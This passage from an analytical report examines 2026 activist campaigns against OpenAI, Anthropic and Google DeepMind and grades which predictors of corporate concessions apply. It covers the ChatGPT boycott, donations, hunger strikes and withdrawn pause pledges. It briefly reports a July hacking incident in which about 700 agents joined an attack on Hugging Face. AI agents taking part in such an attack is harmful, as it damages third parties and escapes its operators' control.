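The new language on surveillance was a real but limited change. Words like "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for monitoring that the government describes as incidental. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions about how far it would go for the government. OpenAI and the Pentagon had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. Because the work is classified, outsiders can't check whether the Pentagon complies.

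The boycotters won no concession on weapons in the amendment. The contract still bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that such weapons are impossible under the deal anyway, because its models run only in the cloud and not on the weapons.

The surveillance clause was also easy to grant, because it put in writing something both sides said they had agreed to all along. OpenAI had already declared mass domestic surveillance a red line before the amendment, and a Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

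It's hard to say how much the boycott contributed, because OpenAI faced complaints from several directions in the three days between the deal and the amendment. The Decoder reports that employees questioned the deal publicly and that users switched to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's App Store. The chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to answer thousands of questions on X. He admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" in a message he first wrote to staff. TechRadar quotes an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who gave a more technical reason for the amendment, that the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal forms of surveillance. Brown's explanation doesn't rule out an effect from the boycott, which could have made those questions more urgent.

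QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants in early March, then 2.5 million, and later about 4.5 million. The 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, so it doesn't show how many people quit. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

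The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. At $20 a month, that would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year. But *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes card data on 174 million consumers, which show that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. If the boycotters were typical, about half would have cancelled within the year anyway. The organisers also claim to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but its shares weren't publicly traded, so there was no market price to check this against.

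In the first weekend, however, managers could see a sudden jump in people deleting the app (almost 600%, according to QuitGPT) and a rival at the top of the download chart, but they didn't yet have these annual figures. The early signs may have alarmed them more than the eventual losses warranted.

### Brockman's political donations

The boycott made some progress on its original demand later in the year. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that they had given $25 million and would withhold the rest.

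This is at most a partial concession, since it covers one executive and one fund, and Brockman said they had "no plans to donate more at this time". OpenAI maintains that he acted in a personal capacity. If so, the company itself has conceded nothing. He seems to have stopped donating, since the fund reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

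*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits OpenAI's staff with making Brockman back down, and the evidence mostly supports that. In an internal message in June, Brockman apologised that the fund had "become so much of a distraction for people here". By July, several employees had given more than $200,000 to a super PAC set up to counter the fund.

The fund was also becoming a burden to the politicians it supported. About 100 Democratic campaign workers asked their party's leaders to refuse its money. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups asking politicians to pledge to reject the fund, and Senator Edward Markey is among those who signed. In McDonnell and Werner's study, politicians returned a larger share of boycotted companies' donations, but here activists, including QuitGPT's organisers, tried to organise the refusals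 themselves.

The boycott may have contributed even if the staff deserve credit. Its organisers say they hope to be a "catalyst" for workers who want to change company policy from within. Engineers might complain to Brockman because they are tired of defending the company to friends who have quit ChatGPT, or because they disliked the donations from the start. Both complaints would sound much the same, so we can't tell from his message which kind he was answering.

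### Marches and hunger strikes

On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race" (photographs in Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco*). None of the three companies halted development. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, police arrested demonstrators at its headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*).

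Hunger strikers have asked for some of the largest concessions. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office to pressure it to stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, who fasted outside DeepMind's London office, asked for less. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other major developers did too. DeepMind would have had to act on that promise only if all the others agreed, but activists could have kept reminding Hassabis of it. Neither company had conceded when the strikes ended.

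Elliot Callender, 22, began a third hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November 2026. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) lists demands that Anthropic stop work on AI that improves itself, stop training AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" into lobbying for a treaty.

No company would agree to those, but TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender offered to stop if any one of eight conditions were met. One was that Anthropic warn its users that AI might kill everyone. InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026) puts the number of users at about 250 million. In the bargaining model, offering a choice of conditions lowers the concession cost to that of the least costly one. Anthropic could easily send the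 warning, but its effect on sales is harder to predict.

Callender backed the demand with a threat of publicity, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if the strike had to go past 40 days, and planned to move on to OpenAI next (Ferreira, 2026, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Although the striker suffers regardless, the company is harmed only if journalists keep covering the strike. In King's data, boycotts by informal groups rarely sustained media coverage, and this strike had one main participant and a few supporters. Callender said that the Anthropic employees who stopped to talk were sympathetic. Their sympathy had produced no concession by the tenth day, when *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between the AI safety movement's sense of urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures.

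### Promises that companies made and withdrew

The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, focuses on promises that companies have already made, and has tracked how well they followed the Seoul commitments. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* reports that many companies fell short, although the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed serious risks such as biological weapons.

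In September 2026 the group accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that releasing the models without these assessments may have broken California law. If so, OpenAI could face legal penalties, which it would not face for breaking a purely voluntary promise.

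In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic voluntarily committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. According to *Do not accept*, a campaign website that cites reporting by TIME, Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead.

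No campaign had won this promise, so withdrawing it doesn't count as breaking a concession. But the promise was public, specific and closely watched, and the company still withdrew it once it judged that keeping it would mean falling behind. Customers don't seem to have punished the company for this. TIME reported the withdrawal on 24 February, and within about a week people angry with OpenAI had made Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store.

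Anthropic also kept its lead in the safety ratings published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scoring a C+ while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored a C (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Four companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause. A ranking does little to penalise a company for weakening its commitments when its rivals do the same.

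OpenAI's customers won a concession that also proved temporary. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o, an older model that some users were fond of. After users protested, it restored the model within days for paying subscribers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. A researcher who followed the case for only a few months would have recorded it as a clear success.

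A legally binding promise has lasted better so far. In 2025 OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let it restructure. The agreement required the nonprofit that controls the company to appoint, within a year, another director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, reports that OpenAI met this term about six weeks early by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Appointing a director is a much smaller concession than a pause, though, so legal enforcement may not be the only reason OpenAI kept this promise.

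### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress in AI, and OpenAI's executives joined Anthropic in asking for stricter safety rules and more government intervention. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that the two companies and Google DeepMind had been working together on safety for several weeks. Yildirim reports that OpenAI was also backing two bills that would require AI developers to undergo independent audits. People who had marched against the AI race two months earlier could easily think they had caused this.

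The order of events suggests that outside campaigns were not the main cause. Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause in June, five weeks before the march. It also moved before OpenAI, although OpenAI faced a boycott that was bringing Anthropic customers. If outside campaigns had been the main cause, the company under the most pressure would probably have moved first.

There were other strong reasons to speak up by September, including the employees' letter and OpenAI's hacking incident, both made public in July. Investigators reported in late August that around 700 agents had joined the attack on one of the victims, Hugging Face. Voters had also turned against AI, and candidates in both US parties were calling for tighter rules, which a company that expects regulation would rather help write.

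The companies had commercial motives too. A limit on everyone would remove the disadvantage that Anthropic had cited as its reason for dropping its own pause. The largest developers might also be able to afford mandatory audits more easily than smaller competitors could.

Outside campaigns therefore probably deserve only a small share of the credit for these statements. They may have had more influence indirectly, by helping to turn the public against the companies, which made new laws more likely. Executives have little reason to admit publicly that protesters swayed them, so internal messages like Brockman's would be better evidence than what they tell reporters.

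The statements were also not concessions in the sense used for the table, since they mostly asked for rules that would bind every developer. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept resisting limits it disliked. Axios reported in the same month that OpenAI was backing a new group that would try to prevent local bans on building data centres.

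## Which findings apply to frontier AI developers

Most of the predictors in the older research depend on the target company having a particular feature. For example, a falling share price can worry managers only if the company's shares are traded, and a boycott can cut sales only if the people who join it were paying customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have some of these features and lack others.

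### Who owns the developers and who pays them

| Developer | Shares | Who controls the votes | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, preparing to list | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Businesses, then subscribers |
| Anthropic | Listed in November 2026 | Seven co-founders, and a trust that picks most directors | Businesses |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, which is listed | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Advertisers |
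| Meta | Listed | Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg | Advertisers |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk | SpaceX's satellite and rocket customers |

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the people in charge at any of the four companies with traded shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares.

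Page and Brin had 52% of Alphabet's votes with less than 11% of its voting stock, according to an undated shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Zuckerberg also has a majority at Meta, through shares with extra votes. Musk controls more than 82% of the votes at SpaceX, where he is chief executive and chairman (AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026)).

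Investors and employees other than Microsoft own about 47% of OpenAI (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*), and Microsoft owns about 27% (The Decoder). The OpenAI Foundation still controls the company.

### Share prices and shareholders

Cracker Barrel changed its policy after 58% of its shareholders' votes went against the board. Activists can't use that route at companies whose founders hold most of the votes, and they might lack the support even if the founders didn't. SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, urged Alphabet's shareholders to vote for formal board oversight of AI. The proposal failed, along with nine others. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) recalculated the results without the ten-vote shares and found that the AI proposal would still have failed. Only the outcomes on executive pay and equal voting rights would have changed.

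Managers might still care about the share price because they own shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that each Anthropic co-founder holds about 1.4% of the company. The better of King and Soule's estimates is that a protest lowers the share price by 0.4%. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, a fall of that size would cost each co-founder about $57 million on paper. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so they would bear about $11 million of that loss themselves.

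The share price matters more to a company about to sell shares. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June (Rijo, 2026, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it could wait out a bad month. Even Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI is probably the most exposed. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) says it "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs.

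SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). If OpenAI sold shares worth $75 billion, a 1% lower price would cost it $750 million, far more than it would spend on writing safety reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company could be ready to list in 2027 (Sina, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*), so activists may have unusual leverage before then.

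Anthropic's public listing is a discouraging precedent for activists. According to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, one of the company's researchers resigned while its lawyers were preparing the offer, and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic still went public without meeting protesters' demands.

Heavy past coverage should also weaken investors' reactions to protests, as it did in King and Soule's data. Journalists write about these companies every day, and Anthropic itself warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported beforehand that the filing would name public hostility to AI as a key risk. People who buy the shares already knowing about these risks learn little from protesters who repeat them.

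The finding on coverage is compatible with the finding that firms which advertise their virtue attract more attacks, because the latter is about which firms activists choose and the former is about how investors then respond. A promise can create new information even about a company that everyone already follows. Investors know that Anthropic considers AI dangerous, but they would not already know if it had skipped one of its own safety tests. If both findings apply, protests about the dangers of AI should barely move a developer's share price, and credible evidence of a broken promise should move it more. Anthropic's shares have traded for too short a time to test this, and OpenAI has no public share price.

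### Consumers, businesses and governments

A consumer boycott of ChatGPT mostly recruits non-paying users. About 95% of its weekly users don't pay, according to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (quoted in Developments Today's *OpenAI is making its revenue priorities more explicit*). OpenAI now shows them advertisements, which were bringing in nearly $1 billion a year by August 2026 (TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*). By then the company had more than a billion weekly users (OpenAI, 2026), so each non-paying user was worth roughly a dollar a year in advertising. If 2.5 million of them quit, OpenAI would lose about $2.5 million a year but save the cost of answering their questions. It would also lose some people who might have subscribed later.

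Paying subscribers matter more, but they are a shrinking part of the business. QuitGPT's organisers claim 200,000 cancellations, which would cost OpenAI about $48 million a year, or 0.12% of its annualised revenue of $40 billion in August. Consumers supplied 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, but by August businesses supplied more than consumers did. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes reports that OpenAI now wants staff to put short-term revenue ahead of gaining users, which would make losing free users matter even less.

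Business customers are a more promising source of pressure than subscribers. They supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and more than 1,000 of them pay over $1 million a year (PitchBook, 2026). Losing 48 customers of that size would cost as much as losing 200,000 subscribers. Activists could look for customers with reputations to protect, as the students did when they persuaded universities to drop Russell Athletic. Business customers are also willing to switch. One chief executive told Axios that the risk of companies moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

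So far these customers seem to be moving to save money. No well-known campaign has tried to organise them over safety, and none has tried to win over the advertisers who fund Google and Meta.

Egorov and Harstad argue that close substitutes should help a boycott, but this holds only if one of the substitutes is better on the disputed issue. In February 2026, people angry about OpenAI's Pentagon contract could switch to Claude, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Someone who wants frontier training to stop has no frontier developer to switch to. Switching is therefore a way to punish a company for behaving worse than its rivals, and is hard to use against a practice they all share.

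Rapid growth can also hide a boycott's effect on revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which he considers disappointing. At that pace, if the company lost a tenth of its revenue, it would recover the loss in less than four weeks.

Governments have more power over the developers than consumers do. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) presents the US government's power to shut Anthropic down as a risk for investors. That power might help activists if officials shared their aims. In the Pentagon dispute, though, the government wanted fewer restrictions, so the company's dependence on it made the safety concession more expensive.

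### News coverage and a slipping reputation

The AI cases support media attention as a predictor of concessions more than they support sales or share prices. Of the eight campaigns coded earlier, four got national or worldwide coverage, and both partial concessions went to campaigns in that group. If coverage made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in five. Most of the less-covered campaigns also asked for a halt to development, so their demands may explain their failure better than their lack of coverage does. The 2023 letter calling for a pause was known worldwide but won no concessions.

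Google published its missing model card a week after *Fortune* drew attention to it, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause during several days of bad publicity. Both concessions were easy to make. The timing is only slight evidence, but coverage probably helps activists win demands that a company can grant without changing its plans.

King found that media coverage mattered more when a company's reputation was already declining. OpenAI fits this best. In June an analyst called it a "precarious moment" for the company, which was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and Brockman later admitted that the first half of the year had been hard. OpenAI has also conceded more than Anthropic. But its setbacks were mainly commercial rather than damage to its reputation, and it faced by far the largest boycott, so we can't tell from this one case whether the setbacks or the size of the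 boycott made the difference.

### Size and safety promises

AI activists concentrated on the three companies that talk most about safety, and none of the eight campaigns singled out Meta or xAI. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Meta has far more users and staff than Anthropic. Convenience may also have been a factor, because the three companies have offices within marching distance of each other in San Francisco. Musk's control of SpaceX may make xAI look like a hopeless target.

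Activists who ask for a safety report should have more success with larger developers, because a report costs a large developer little more than a small one. Halting training costs a larger developer more, but a hunger strike probably doesn't harm it more.

Frontier AI developers' promises are unusually useful to activists. All five developers have published frameworks that describe how they will test for and respond to severe risks, and Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". PauseAI could therefore accuse Google of breaking its word instead of having to persuade the public that safety reports matter. But PauseAI won only the name of one tester, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when keeping it became too burdensome.

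If activists keep attacking the companies that promise the most, those companies have a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing already plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal business.

### Boards and committees that could say no

OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies with more formal power than the responsibility committees that McDonnell and colleagues studied. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's own board. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says the committee can stop the release of a model. In a later update, the group says directors can't consider shareholders' financial interests in such decisions (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It also writes there that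 the committee "supposedly" has the power to stop a release, which suggests some doubt about how this works in practice.

An Anthropic trustee with no shares loses nothing when the share price falls, so a threat to the price gives that trustee little personal reason to act. Evidence that the company is neglecting its purpose might give the trustee a stronger reason. The four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a national security think tank. Mowshowitz judges the trust to be a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

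Alphabet's structure is more conventional. It created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 (Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary*, 2026), and Page and Brin remain directors (Alphabet, 2026).

None of these bodies is known to have granted a campaign's demand. The earlier research also measured openness by how companies handled shareholder proposals, and OpenAI has no public shareholders to submit any. Nobody has tested whether a safety board makes a developer more receptive, though the idea is reasonable.

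### Employees

The evidence is strongest for pressure from employees, because staff protests preceded both Google's withdrawal from Project Maven and Brockman's retreat from political donations. Managers listen to staff because each employee brings in so much money. Anthropic, for example, earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 with about 5,300 staff, or roughly $3 million per employee.

Those employees also have a lot to lose from a slowdown, since share-based pay came to $2.2 billion over the same period, an average of about $415,000 each.

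### What different demands would cost

A developer that publishes a safety report spends some staff time and risks embarrassment. Failing to publish one may be illegal in California, which is the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's Astra models, so refusing can now be worse for the developer than publishing. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is more intrusive, but by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic has accepted this without waiting for rivals.

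A company that refuses a military use can lose a contract and the government's goodwill, and a competitor may take the work, as OpenAI did after Anthropic refused. When that happens, activists win a concession from one company while the practice continues at another.

Delaying a new model is much more expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. If the company stopped releasing models, all of its models would be older than that within six months. It would not necessarily lose that revenue, because customers would keep using its newest model unless a rival offered something better. The cost of a delay therefore depends largely on what rivals do.

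Halting training altogether would be the most expensive of these demands. Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and according to Mowshowitz, it claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. It has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and would presumably still owe much of that if it stopped training.

A company worried about its rivals might agree to halt if they do too. Suppose a six-month halt would cost a developer $50 billion if it acted alone, because customers would leave, but only $5 billion if every developer halted. A campaign that threatens $1 billion of harm can't win either kind of halt, but it might win a promise to halt if every other developer does. If managers see a 10% chance that the others will join, the promise has an expected cost of $500 million, which is less than the threatened harm.

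The promise gets more expensive as others sign. Once four of the five developers have signed, the fifth knows that its signature will trigger the halt, so it faces the full $5 billion cost and refuses. Activists could collect the early promises fairly easily and still fail to get a halt. They would need to threaten the last company with at least five times as much harm, or persuade a government to make it halt. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a joint halt would cost each company more than the harm activists can threaten. It disappears if managers believe that a joint halt would protect their own company from a serious danger. Some executives who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter may believe this.

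Each company would also have to verify that the others had stopped, including any developers outside the agreement. An agreement between competitors to slow down might raise problems under competition law too.

The two hunger strikers outside DeepMind in 2025 asked for almost exactly this kind of promise and did not get it. Keeping the promise would probably have required little of DeepMind, but that was evidently not enough, perhaps because the strike threatened the company with so little harm. Anthropic may be a better target. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does, so activists could ask it to state precisely which companies would have to stop and how it would check.

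### Whether one concession spreads

The same fear of rivals means that a concession by one frontier developer may not spread to the others. When a concession is expensive, a rival gains by refusing to match it. There are only a few frontier developers and they watch each other closely, which should help concessions spread, but it could also help retreats spread. Four companies have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, so retreats may spread at least as easily as commitments.

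Inexpensive practices could spread more like same-sex partner benefits did. If a developer known for resisting activists began publishing full safety reports, its competitors might conclude that the reports were good for business, or at least harmless. No AI case has tested this yet.

### How far the older results carry over

The older studies mostly cover large listed US companies between 1962 and 2009. Few of those companies' founders are likely to have had such firm control of shareholder votes. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that only about 10% of companies that went public in the roughly 45 years before 2025 had more than one class of stock. Managers in the older studies therefore usually had more reason to worry about unhappy shareholders.

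The demands also differ. Most campaigns in those samples asked a company to change an advertisement, a supplier or an employment policy while it kept selling the same products. A developer that agreed to stop training would be giving up its main business. The closest parallel in the older data is probably the nuclear power station at Shoreham, and protest was only one of the reasons it was abandoned.

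Activists who warn about future AI systems also have less evidence of harm to show the public. The students who campaigned against Russell Athletic could bring laid-off workers to speak on campus. OpenAI's hacking incident in July 2026 is the nearest equivalent, but the worst harms activists fear haven't happened.

Even a finding that fully applies to frontier AI developers would be little help in predicting what any one of the five companies will do. An average across hundreds of firms leaves out what may matter most here, such as whether Musk is willing to negotiate at all. The general idea that companies compare what they would lose by refusing with what they would lose by conceding should apply better than the published percentages. The grades below are judgements about whether each predictor can help forecast concessions by these five developers.

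| Predictor | What it requires | Position at the five developers | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling share price | Managers who answer to shareholders or need to sell shares | Four have traded shares, but insiders control the votes; OpenAI may be vulnerable before it lists | Doubtful |
| Lost consumer sales | Boycotters who pay, and a better alternative | Most ChatGPT users pay nothing; advertisers fund Google and Meta | Doubtful |
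| Lost business sales | Large customers who care about the demand | Crucial to OpenAI and Anthropic, but so far they switch to save money | Plausible but untested |
| Media attention | Coverage that tells people something new | Easy to attract; followed by small concessions only | Supported by AI cases, for cheap demands |
| Recent reputational decline | Managers who fear further damage | Fits OpenAI in 2026 best | Plausible but untested |
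| Size | Harm that grows faster than the cost of conceding | May hold for safety reports, but not for halting training | Doubtful |
| Safety promises | Specific claims that outsiders can check | All five have published frameworks, which they can rewrite | Supported by AI cases for attracting campaigns; doubtful for winning costly concessions |
| Internal structures | Directors who can act on outside criticism | Strongest on paper at OpenAI and Anthropic | Plausible but untested |
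| Spillover | Rivals that fear being next or learn from a concession | Rivals can gain by refusing to follow | Plausible but untested for cheap demands; doubtful for costly ones |
| Talent | Scarce staff who share the demand | Holds for top researchers, though many own shares | Supported by AI cases, for demands that don't reduce the company's value |
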